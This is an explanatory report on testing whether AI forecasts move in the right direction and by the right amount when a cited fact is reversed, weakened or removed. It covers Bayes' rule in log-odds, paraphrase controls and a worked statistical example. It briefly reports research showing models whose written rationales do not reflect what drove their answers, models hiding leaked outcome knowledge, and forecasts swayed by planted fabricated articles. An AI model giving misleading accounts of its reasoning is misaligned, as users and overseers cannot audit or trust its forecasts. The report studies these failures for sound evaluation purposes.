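# Testing whether AI forecasts move the right way, and by the right amount, when their evidence is changed

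## What is tested when a fact behind a forecast is changed?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a future event will happen, as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. People make such forecasts in tournaments and on prediction markets, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make them too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, describes the usual process, in which the model receives a yes-or-no question, gathers evidence, and then gives a probability. A forecast of 1 expresses certainty that the event will happen, 0 expresses certainty that it will not, and a value such as 0.3 expresses uncertainty, with some evidence favoring one outcome.

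A forecast often comes with a rationale, the written reasons for its probability. A cited fact is a piece of evidence that the forecaster claims in the rationale to have relied on. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that a fictional central bank will cut its interest rate in March at 67%, explaining that inflation was lower than expected last month, so the bank has room to cut. The inflation report is the cited fact. Without it, the forecast would be 40%.

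An experimenter can now rewrite the report so that inflation came in above forecast, and ask the question again. If the forecaster used the report as its rationale describes, the new probability should be lower. Working out how much lower is harder and takes some arithmetic. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, expects a reasonable reasoner to judge both whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely and by how much.

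### Why not wait for the outcome?

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait for the outcome and then score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The wait can be long. In the geopolitical tournament that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, questions stayed open for weeks or months. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) are more concerned with long-range questions, which matter a great deal for decisions but may take too many years to resolve to be useful in an evaluation.

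Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence about a single probability. Suppose the bank does cut in March. The forecast of 67% gets a Brier score of 0.11, and a rival forecast of 95%, made from the same inflation report, gets 0.0025. If the report justified only 67%, the rival was overconfident and got its much better score by luck. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) make this argument in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using the question of whether GPT-6 would come out in 2025. If it had, the score would have favoured a model that guessed 100% early on over one that stayed at 55% because there was little news, although the second model had reasoned better. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck, but an average does not show which facts changed any one forecast.

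A forecast's written rationale may not show which evidence the forecast depended on. Good reasons are easy to write afterwards, and Karvetski and colleagues note that an explanation can sound detailed and persuasive without the judgment behind it being accurate. With language models, the text may also have had nothing to do with the number. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer already settled, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning can persuade without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a user cannot meaningfully audit a forecast if the reasoning omits or misstates the evidence behind the number. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe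 in *LEAP* that many forecasting systems also have the model read all the collected evidence together and return one forecast, which can obscure what each item contributed.

Changing one fact is a way round this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from the admission that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. An explanation does imply predictions, though. If a model misreads a piece of code because the parameter names are misleading, then renaming the parameters should cure the error, and anyone can rename them and look. In the same way, "67%, because inflation came in below forecast" implies that a different inflation report should produce a different forecast. Nobody has to wait until March to find out. (Whether a correct response also proves that the written rationale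 shaped the number is a separate matter, since a model can react to a fact in its prompt without relying on the sentence it wrote about it.)

### Ways to change the fact

The idea predates language-model forecasters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed it from software engineering to test language-processing programs, such as those that rate the sentiment of tweets. In what they call an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline, and expects the same rating. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should affect the rating in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the rating more positive. Neither test requires knowing the correct rating of the original tweet, so applying them to forecasts does not require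 knowing the outcome.

For forecasts, it helps to distinguish a few more kinds of edit. In the example, the original sentence is "Inflation came in below forecast", and the forecast with that sentence included is 67%.

| Edit | What happens to the cited fact | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, by negation | Its negation replaces it | "Inflation did not come in below forecast" | Down, to less than 40% |
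| Reversal, by opposite | Its opposite replaces it | "Inflation came in above forecast" | Down, to less than 40% |
| Weakening | It becomes less telling but still points to a cut | "Inflation came in barely below forecast" | Down, but not as far as 40% |
| Strengthening | It becomes more telling | "Inflation came in far below forecast" | Up |
| Removal | It disappears and nothing takes its place | No sentence about inflation | Down, to 40% |
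| Control edit | Only the wording changes, or something irrelevant joins it | "Inflation was lower than forecast" | None |

The negation of a fact covers more cases than its opposite. "Did not come in below forecast" includes a figure exactly on forecast, which is mild news, as well as a figure above it. "Came in above forecast" excludes the mild case, so it is usually worse news for anyone expecting a cut. An experimenter who writes one sentence but calculates the expected change for the other will get the wrong amount. Deleting the report only removes a reason to expect a cut, whereas reversing it adds a reason against one.

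"Weakening" has a related but different meaning in research on defeasible inference, which is inference that later information can undermine. There, an added sentence strengthens or weakens a *hypothesis*. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a group of people is sitting around a rectangular table, and the hypothesis is that they have a work meeting. Learning that the people are toddlers weakens the hypothesis by counting against it. In this report's table, weakening a cited fact means that the fact still supports the same side, but less strongly.

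The control edit is needed because forecasts vary even when the evidence stays the same. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model is not worthless just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A forecaster that shifts by two points when a sentence is rephrased may still be useful, but a two-point shift after a fact is reversed is then no evidence that it responded to the reversal.

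### Odds, log-odds and the likelihood ratio

Advice on how far to move a forecast is usually given in words rather than numbers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides environments for training and testing forecasting agents, advises them to move a forecast substantially on strong, specific evidence and only a little on weak or ambiguous evidence. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify an amount. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the amount and is simplest when written in odds.

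The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A forecast of 40% means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2:3. An even chance is 1:1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. In the example, a below-forecast inflation report has probability 0.75 if a cut is coming and 0.25 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the ratio were 1, the report would not be evidence either way, and if it were below 1, the report would be evidence against a cut. Neither probability alone determines how strong the evidence is. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with oysters from two bays. In the first bay, 4% of oysters with pearls are blue, and 8%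 of those without pearls are blue. In the second bay, the figures are 13% and 26%. Blue oysters are much more common in the second bay, but the ratio is 1:2 in both, so a blue shell is equally strong evidence against a pearl in either bay.

In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For the central bank, this gives 2:3 times 3, which is 2:1, or a probability of two in three, so the forecast should be 67%. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, justified the rule by counting cases, which also works here. Imagine 1,000 such occasions. The bank cuts on 400 of them, and 300 of those 400 had a low inflation report. It does not cut on the other 600, and 150 of those had a low report too. A forecaster who knows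 that the report was low needs to consider only the 450 occasions with a low report, and the bank cuts on 300 of them, or two in three.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log-odds of a forecast are the logarithm of p/(1−p). With natural logarithms, the central-bank forecast starts at −0.41, the inflation report adds 1.10, and the result is 0.69, which is 67% again. Turing worked this way because a codebreaker has to combine many small clues. He measured them in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In his example, a man has died, and the odds that heart failure killed him start at 1:4, or −6 decibans. The man died in his bed (4.3 decibans in favour), his father had died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Adding these to the starting −6 gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16:1.

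Adding up pieces of evidence in this way is valid only if they are independent once the answer is known. In Turing's example, sleeping on the ground floor must not make a man more likely to have died in bed, either among men who died of heart failure or among the rest. Economic news often breaks this condition. Falling fuel prices and a low inflation report are largely the same news, so a forecaster that adds both at full strength counts that news twice.

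Log-odds also correct an impression that percentages give. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but they call for very different amounts of evidence:

| Move | Odds before | Odds after | Likelihood ratio needed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 8.1 | 99 | 12.2 | 2.50 |
| 40% to 67% | 0.67 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.10 |
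| 95% to 98.3% | 19 | 57 | 3 | 1.10 |

Moving from 89% to 99% takes about six times as much evidence, in log-odds, as moving from 50% to 60%. An example from Arbital starts at 50% and adds five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Each piece of evidence is equally strong, but the increase it produces shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3.

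Paleka and colleagues object to simple percentage gaps for the same reason. In one of their checks, a forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it will not. The two should add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, so a linear measure gives both pairs the same score. Their preferred measure, based on the profit a trader could guarantee from the inconsistency, is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

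The last two rows of the table matter for test design because the same inflation report that raises a forecast by 27 points from 40% raises it by only about 3 from 95%. The distance between a forecast and 0% or 100% is its headroom. A forecaster with little headroom can seem unresponsive when the change is measured in percentage points, even if it is responding exactly as it should. If a model has already answered 100%, as Jhang points out, supporting information cannot raise the answer, so nobody can tell whether the model responded to it.

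### Four ways to fail

Suppose a forecaster answers 40% without the inflation report. When an experimenter adds the report, which is the reverse of removing it, the answer should rise to 67%. The forecaster can get this wrong in four ways.

The forecast may stay at 40%, or shift no more than it would after a control edit. Barez and colleagues apply this test to reasoning in general. They consider an assertion irrelevant to an answer if replacing the assertion with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. By this test, a forecaster that cites inflation but gives the same forecast whether inflation rose or fell does not appear to have used it.

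The forecast may move the wrong way, say to 30%. This is the easiest failure to establish, because you don't need a likelihood ratio to show it, only agreement that low inflation makes a cut more likely.

The forecast may move too little (under-updating). An answer of 50% is in the right direction but shifts the log-odds by only 0.41, a little over a third of the 1.10 that the report warrants. The forecast may also move too much (over-updating). An answer of 85% shifts the log-odds by 2.14, nearly double the warranted amount, as if the likelihood ratio were 8.5 instead of 3.

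To diagnose under-updating or over-updating, testers must fix the expected shift, the change that the altered fact *should* cause, before the test. In the example, this shift is stipulated to be 1.10 in log-odds. For a real central bank, somebody has to supply the 0.75 and the 0.25, either from the forecaster's own stated probabilities or from some outside standard, and a mistake there will make a sound forecaster appear to under-update or over-update. Averages can also hide errors. A forecaster that answers 50% on half of such questions and 85% on the other half moves by an average of 1.27 in log-odds, not far from the correct 1.10, even though every answer is wrong.

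## How can one fact be changed so that the response can be traced to it?

Suppose an experimenter rewrites the inflation report to show high inflation, and the forecast drops from 67% to 50%. The news of high inflation may have caused the drop, but the cause could also be the new wording, a contradiction between the rewritten report and another passage in the prompt, or chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The experimenter has to rule out the other causes, and most of that work comes before the second forecast.

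The tester picks a fact that the rationale relies on, writes the edits, and corrects every other passage that depends on the fact. The tester then asks for a forecast in a new conversation, repeats the call several times, and compares the result with the effect of control edits.

### Choosing the fact

The search for a fact to change starts with the forecast's rationale. If there are many rationales, another model can read them. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) planted invented news articles in the material that forecasting systems read. They then had a model judge whether each rationale rested on the invented event, and one author spot-checked the model's labels. A model can judge in the same way whether a rationale rests on a genuine fact.

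A rationale may omit evidence that shaped the forecast, a problem that *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also notes in reasoning models. It therefore makes sense to edit one or two facts that the rationale does not mention, as well as those it cites. If the forecast responds as strongly to the uncited facts as to the cited ones, the citations are a poor guide to what the forecast depends on.

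A cited fact is suitable only if people agree on which way it should move the forecast. The governor's resignation would matter to a rate decision, but reasonable people could disagree about the direction. The fact also must not settle the question. If a passage reports that the bank has already announced a cut, reversing it tests only reading comprehension. Finally, the original forecast must leave enough room to move in the direction the edit should push it.

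The model must also not know the outcome. If the bank's March decision was in the training data, the model may recall it and give the inflation report no weight. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to check against, so a rationale that appears to follow the instruction may still hide leaked knowledge. Models trained to reason at length showed the largest gaps between pretended and real ignorance, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. Zhang and Stadie instead used recent questions, and first asked each model, without search, about 20 dated events from 2026. Every model answered "unknown" to all 20. A question about a fictional bank avoids the problem, but it is less like the ones forecasters face in practice.

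### Writing the edits

Suppose the model reads four short passages before it forecasts the March decision. The statistics office reports January inflation, a market report describes the reaction of bond yields, a news item quotes the governor, and a labour report shows that unemployment held at 4.8%. The labour report stays the same throughout, while the other three change as follows.

| Version | Statistics office | Market report | Governor |
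|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Prices rose 2.1%; economists had forecast 2.5% | Bond yields fell after the figure | The governor called the figure encouraging |
| Reversal, by opposite | Prices rose 2.9%; economists had forecast 2.5% | Bond yields rose after the figure | The governor called the figure discouraging |
| Reversal, by negation | Prices did not rise by less than the 2.5% that economists had forecast | Bond traders studied the figure | The governor commented on the figure |
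| Weakening | Prices rose 2.4%; economists had forecast 2.5% | Bond yields edged down after the figure | The governor called the figure mildly encouraging |
| Strengthening | Prices rose 1.5%; economists had forecast 2.5% | Bond yields fell sharply after the figure | The governor called the figure very encouraging |
| Removal | No passage | No passage | No passage |
| Control: paraphrase | Prices increased 2.1%; economists had forecast 2.5% | Bond yields dropped after the figure | The governor called the figure heartening |
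| Control: irrelevant sentence | Original, after the sentence "The office published its report online" | Original | Original |

The reversal by opposite changes one figure and two words, and the paraphrase changes three words, so the two edits are about the same size. In the reversal by negation, the market report and the governor's remark are deliberately vague, because a sentence about rising yields would imply a high figure rather than one exactly on forecast.

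All three passages have to change together. If "bond yields fell" stays beside an inflation figure of 2.9%, the evidence conflicts, and a model that changes its forecast only a little may be weighing it sensibly. But a passage that reflects the changed fact can also add evidence. If bond traders knew something else about the bank's plans, a rise in yields is further evidence against a cut, beyond the inflation figure. The experimenter must then work out how far the three passages together should move the forecast. If the traders and the governor were reacting only to the inflation figure, the three passages are no stronger evidence than the figure alone. It is simpler to leave the other two passages out of every version, though real news often includes such passages.

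None of the edits mentions the chance of a cut, because a phrase such as "making a March cut unlikely" would supply the conclusion that the model is supposed to infer. Zhang and Stadie followed a similar rule for their stock questions. The planted article reported an event but contained no price figure or forecast, so the model had to infer the direction itself.

### Changing the evidence or changing the rationale

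The experimenter could also edit the model's own rationale and leave the evidence unchanged. For example, they could change "inflation came in below forecast" to "inflation came in above forecast" and have the model continue from the altered text to a probability. This tests whether the probability depends on the written reasoning, whereas editing the evidence tests whether it depends on the fact.

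A test of whether a forecast responds to its evidence should edit the evidence rather than the model's rationale, because a null result means different things in the two cases. After an edit to the rationale, the original inflation report is still in the prompt, so a model that keeps its original forecast may have trusted the report over the altered sentence. The forecast may also have been largely settled before the model wrote anything. Sarfati and colleagues examined this with EF-32B, a model trained for forecasting, on news questions with short written answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer at once. On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after normal reasoning on 67% of questions, and the model stated nearly the same confidence either way. A forecast of this kind could depend heavily on the inflation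 report and still not move when someone edits the reasoning.

### Altered facts that the model might reject

An altered fact may contradict the model's training data. If the bank is real and its true January figure was 2.1%, a report of 2.9% is false, and a weak response would mean that the model had correctly discounted it.

In practice, models seem to disbelieve very little of the evidence they are given. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that ask whether, given certain clinical trials, an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They had a separate model replace the treatment throughout the questions and trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They inspected 50 records of each kind to confirm that the model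 had changed every trial. Nine models then answered the questions and were allowed to answer "uncertain".

When the prompt included the trial reports, the models answered much as they had for the real treatments. Without the reports they chose "uncertain" more often, so they had some relevant knowledge but did not use it when they had evidence to read. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, changing the treatment raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. The models rarely noted anything odd in their written reasoning. In a case study of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports.

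The wording of these questions may account for part of the result. "Given these studies" invites the model to report what the studies found, whereas a forecast question is about what will happen. But Zhang and Stadie found similar behaviour when newer models made forecasts. They added an invented article to the prompt and tracked the forecasts that had originally opposed its direction. On stock questions, 82% of these switched to the article's side, pooled across GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. On prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases, 74% switched across the same three models and Grok 4.20. Only 4–6% of the rationales on the stock questions expressed doubt that the event was real.

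So a weak response to an altered fact is rarely a sign of disbelief. The greater danger is that the model responds to any new material on the topic, whatever it reports. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) gives an example in which five fabricated articles raised a model's forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. The model's reasoning cited them as "recent confirmed developments". Under Bayes' rule, that move requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 108. Because the experiment added five articles at once, it changed both the content and the amount of text. Zhang and Stadie separated the two by replacing an invented article with a genuine one that the system had not yet read. The genuine article changed the decision on 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the invented one. Replacing a passage, as in the central-bank table,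 keeps the number of passages constant and avoids most of this problem.

To check whether an edited passage looks fabricated, an experimenter could mix it with four genuine ones, ask another model which of the five is fabricated, and rewrite the edited passage if the model picks it far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. This forced choice works better than asking a model whether it believes a single passage. When Zhang and Stadie asked four models about one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the invented articles as fabricated but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of cases. Small edits should be harder to detect than whole inventions, since a genuine article with one altered figure passed a filter that rejected the fully invented articles.

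Changing a few words is not enough when the altered fact would have affected weeks of later news. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose building a consistent set of documents for a fictional history that departs from the real one on a chosen divergence date. Documents from before that date would be real. A model would write the later ones in chronological order and in the style of real news, with further checks for contradictions. To choose the date, they suggest asking a model for the event's probability at several past dates and picking one when the outcome was still uncertain, for example at 60%.

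Lee and colleagues proposed using fictional documents to train forecasters, but have not tested the idea. Their documents lead to the opposite outcome, such as a failed rocket launch in place of a successful one. Documents for a reversal test must instead stop before the outcome and contain only the altered fact and its consequences. In the central bank example, the divergence date would be the day of the inflation release. Each extra document makes the fictional history more believable, but it also increases the risk that the writer will include something else that bears on the decision, such as a remark about weak growth.

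### Asking again

Testers should give the model each version in a new conversation. If the reversed report follows the original in the same conversation, the prompt contains two incompatible reports and the model's earlier answer of 67%. The forecast might then change only slightly because the model stayed close to that answer. Everything else should stay fixed, including the question, its date, the order of the passages, the instructions and the version of the model.

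A forecaster that searches for its own evidence may never retrieve the edited passage. Zhang and Stadie also added the invented article to a news archive and let the systems search for themselves. A system that retrieved five passages, by a mix of keywords and similarity of meaning, found the article in only 15% of runs. In those runs, 76% of opposing forecasts switched sides, compared with 20% when the system did not find the article. Unless experimenters record what the system retrieved, they cannot tell whether an unchanged forecast means that the fact had no effect or that the system never retrieved it. The simplest solution is to save the passages from the original run and supply the same set each time, changing only the fact being tested.

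The 20% that switched without seeing the article show why one call per version is not enough. Zhang and Stadie also ran the same stock questions twice with no planted article, and 17% of the opposing forecasts still switched sides. These forecasts were predicted returns, many of them close to zero, so a tiny fluctuation could turn a predicted gain into a predicted loss.

Averaging repeated calls divides this noise by the square root of the number of calls. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the average of 5 calls has a standard error of 0.13, and the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.07. In their experiment on removing articles, Sarfati and colleagues averaged three answers per prompt and reran the unedited prompts in the same way, so that the comparison did not depend on one early answer. A new baseline is particularly important if the experimenter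 chose questions because of their first forecasts, because a forecast that was high partly by chance will tend to be lower next time, even without an edit.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot replace asking it more questions. Twenty answers about the central bank share the same wording and news, so they give a precise measurement of only one case. Zhang and Stadie, and also Sarfati and colleagues, allowed for this by resampling whole questions rather than single answers when they calculated their margins of error.

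### Every edit also changes the wording

Repetition does not remove the effect of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe every edit meant to change one fact as a compound treatment, because it also changes the text, and the model may react to that. A difference between the responses to two prompts is therefore weak evidence of the fact's effect until the experimenter knows how much the response changes when the prompt is reworded without changing its facts.

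The paper's opening example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, chosen so that the patient's gender should not affect the answer. Swapping the gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases. That rate alone is not evidence of gender bias, because paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. So the larger model did respond to gender, but the effect was much smaller than 7.4%.

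For each question, the researchers measured what fraction of the tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads) the gender swap had changed, then had another model write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same fraction. This matching matters because larger rewordings change more answers. In a separate set of patient cases, as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers about whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. If a paraphrase changed much more or much less text than the edit, the comparison would understate or overstate the edit's effect.

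Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a set of patient cases that other researchers had used to argue that models react to gender and writing style. Two versions of Llama 3.1 answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 cases. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Two models, three questions, four edits and five measures of change made 120 tests. When they compared the edits with matched paraphrases, only 5 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

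These results depend on the choice of control. Yang and colleagues also tried putting the same irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment," before each case. Compared with this control, both style edits had significant effects, but they also changed far more text than the added sentence did. The gender edits had no larger effect than either control. The paraphrases were also imperfectly matched to the style edits, which typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. For edits that changed over 20%, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close to the intended size, and the others changed too little. This makes the one positive finding, on colourful language, somewhat less secure.

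Another control was to sample the unedited prompt ten times and test whether the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this test, but 12 of those were not significant when compared with the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not fully explain the difference. Still, an experimenter who only repeats the original prompt would probably mistake many effects of wording for effects of the fact.

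A control can also be so strict that it misses real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect a known one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the paraphrase rate. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect. A forecast test can include both checks. An announcement that the bank will cut in March should raise the forecast to nearly 100%, and moving the release of the inflation report by one minute should leave it unchanged.

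The paraphrase control can hide a real effect. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, particularly in medical text, which makes the control too demanding. A small effect could also go undetected with only 100 cases. A non-significant result therefore means that the edit was indistinguishable from rewording, not that the fact had no effect. Experimenters can also check whether wording explains the change by writing the same reversal in several ways. If "prices rose 2.9%" and "inflation overshot forecasts by 0.4 points" lower the forecast by similar amounts, the wording is an unlikely explanation.

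### Measuring the difference

Many experiments report a flip rate, the share of answers that change from yes to no or from no to yes. This measure suits diagnoses better than forecasts. A forecast that falls from 95% to 85% is still on the "yes" side, so it doesn't count as a flip, even though its log-odds have fallen by 1.21, more than the 1.10 that the original inflation report was worth. A change from 51% to 49% does count as a flip but may be only noise.

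Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures based on the full probabilities. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They calculate it twice for each prompt, once between the original and the targeted edit and once between the original and the paraphrase. They then use a paired *t*-test to check whether the first value is larger on average. Pairing accounts for some questions being more sensitive than others to any change. These calculations require the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, which the makers of some commercial models do not release. A forecaster states its probability, so an experimenter can use the log-odds of that number instead.

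A reversal test is partly meant to check the direction of a change, which a divergence doesn't measure. Suppose an edit always raises the log-odds by 1, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest. Both change the answers by about the same amount, but only the edit changes them in a consistent direction. This affects how to read another result from Yang and colleagues, who re-examined 70 decision scenarios. Changing the person described from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model, but the effect was not significant against paraphrases after correction for the number of tests. Those tests compared only the size of the changes, so they leave open whether the shift was consistent in direction.

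For edits with a predicted direction, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

Δ = β × d + error

Here Δ is the forecast after the edit minus the forecast after the paraphrase, in log-odds, and d is +1 if the edit should raise the forecast and −1 if it should lower it. The coefficient β is the average shift in the predicted direction. They tested this on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, a highly statistically significant effect. But these edits flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did, because most answers had log-odds much too far from zero for a shift of half a unit to reverse them.

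### When has a forecast not moved?

Sarfati and colleagues counted a shift of more than 5 percentage points as clear. A threshold in log-odds is better, because a 5-point shift represents more evidence near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The experimenter should fix the threshold before seeing the results and then check whether the conclusion depends on it. Zhang and Stadie repeated their threshold-based analyses at half and twice their chosen value and reached the same conclusions.

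A test with few questions will miss most effects, so failing to find a significant shift does not show that the forecast stayed still. The experimenter can conclude that there was no meaningful change only if the whole margin of error lies within the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, an estimated shift of 0.05 with a range from −0.08 to 0.18 supports that conclusion, but the same estimate with a range from −0.60 to 0.70 is inconclusive.

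A forecast near 0% or 100% can move only a few percentage points closer to that extreme. In log-odds, a step from 99% to 98% is a shift of 0.70, so rounding to whole percentages can look like a response to evidence. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. Extreme forecasts may be common in some systems because training a model on the outcomes of events can push its forecasts towards the extremes, as Lee and colleagues note. The experimenter can restrict the test to questions with original forecasts between, for example, 10% and 90%, and report how many questions that excludes. Alternatively, the experimenter can replace forecasts below 1% with 1% and those above 99% with 99%, then check that other cut-offs give the same result.

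### A worked analysis

The numbers below are invented. Six questions each have an original version, a length-matched paraphrase and a reversal. Each forecast is the average of several calls. Shifts are in log-odds, and a positive shift means the forecast moved in the direction the *reversal* should produce, even in the paraphrase column.

| Question | Predicted direction | Original | Paraphrase | Reversal | Reversal shift | Paraphrase shift | Difference |
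|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | Down | 67% | 64% | 35% | 1.33 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| Strike closes a port | Up | 30% | 34% | 45% | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Parliament passes a bill | Down | 58% | 61% | 51% | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| Ceasefire holds | Down | 45% | 41% | 43% | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Regulator approves a merger | Down | 80% | 78% | 55% | 1.19 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| Harvest falls below average | Up | 25% | 22% | 40% | 0.69 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

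All six reversals moved the forecast in the predicted direction, by an average of 0.70. The paraphrases moved forecasts by about 0.15 in one direction or the other, but these shifts mostly offset each other, leaving an average of 0.05. The average difference between the two shifts is 0.65, which is β in the signed regression. Both shifts are measured from the same original forecast, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the last column is the difference between the forecasts for the paraphrased and reversed versions.

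The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.48, and dividing that by the square root of 6 gives a standard error of 0.20. The average of 0.65 is therefore 3.3 standard errors above zero. If the reversals had no effect beyond rewording, an average at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time with six questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 1.16, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The flip rate would have captured very little of this effect, because only the central-bank forecast crossed 50%.

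The average across questions does not show whether the model used the changed fact in any one of them. Reversing the fact lowered the ceasefire forecast from 45% to 43%, which would count as a move in the correct direction, but paraphrasing the evidence alone lowered it to 41%. More calls to the model would reduce the noise in each number, but one paraphrase would still give little information about how far rewording can move this forecast. The experimenter needs several paraphrases of the ceasefire evidence to measure that. If they produced forecasts ranging from 41% to 48%, a forecast of 43% after the reversal would be no evidence that the model had used the fact.

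## How far should the forecast move by its own probabilities?

Suppose that reversing the inflation report lowers the forecast from 67% to 50%, and that no paraphrase has a comparable effect. The forecaster has responded to the fact, but perhaps not by enough. The right amount depends on how strongly low inflation is associated with rate cuts, which the forecaster can estimate. Before the test, the experimenter asks it for three probabilities: the probability of a cut without seeing the inflation report (the prior, 0.40 in this example), the probability of a below-forecast report if a cut is coming (0.75), and the probability of such a report if no cut is coming (0.25). The last two are called likelihoods. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the forecast should be after each edit. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities fit together as the rules of probability require.

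### From likelihoods to an expected shift

Removing the report divides the odds by 3, which takes the forecast from 67% back to 40%.

Negating the fact moves the forecast further than removing it. A fact and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, so "inflation did not come in below forecast" has probability 0.25 if a cut is coming and 0.75 if not, a likelihood ratio of one third. Multiplying the odds of 2:3 by 1/3 gives 2:9, or a probability of 18%. Going from 2:1 to 2:9 divides the odds by 9, so the log-odds fall by ln 9, or 2.20, which is twice the fall for removal.

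For any edit to a single fact, the calculation is

expected shift = ln(likelihood ratio of the new fact) − ln(likelihood ratio of the old fact)

where a removed fact counts as having a ratio of 1. The prior cancels out. A forecaster that misstates its prior will therefore give the wrong percentages, but the expected shift in log-odds will still be right.

The other edits require probabilities for more outcomes than "below forecast or not". Suppose that, if a cut is coming, inflation is far below forecast with probability 0.50, barely below with 0.25, on forecast with 0.15 and above with 0.10. If no cut is coming, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50, in the same order.

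| Edit | New fact | Likelihood ratio | Coherent forecast | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below forecast | 3 | 67% | 0 |
| Strengthening | Far below forecast | 5 | 77% | +0.51 |
| Weakening | Barely below forecast | 1.67 | 53% | −0.59 |
| Removal | None | 1 | 40% | −1.10 |
| Reversal, by negation | Not below forecast | 0.33 | 18% | −2.20 |
| Reversal, by opposite | Above forecast | 0.20 | 12% | −2.71 |

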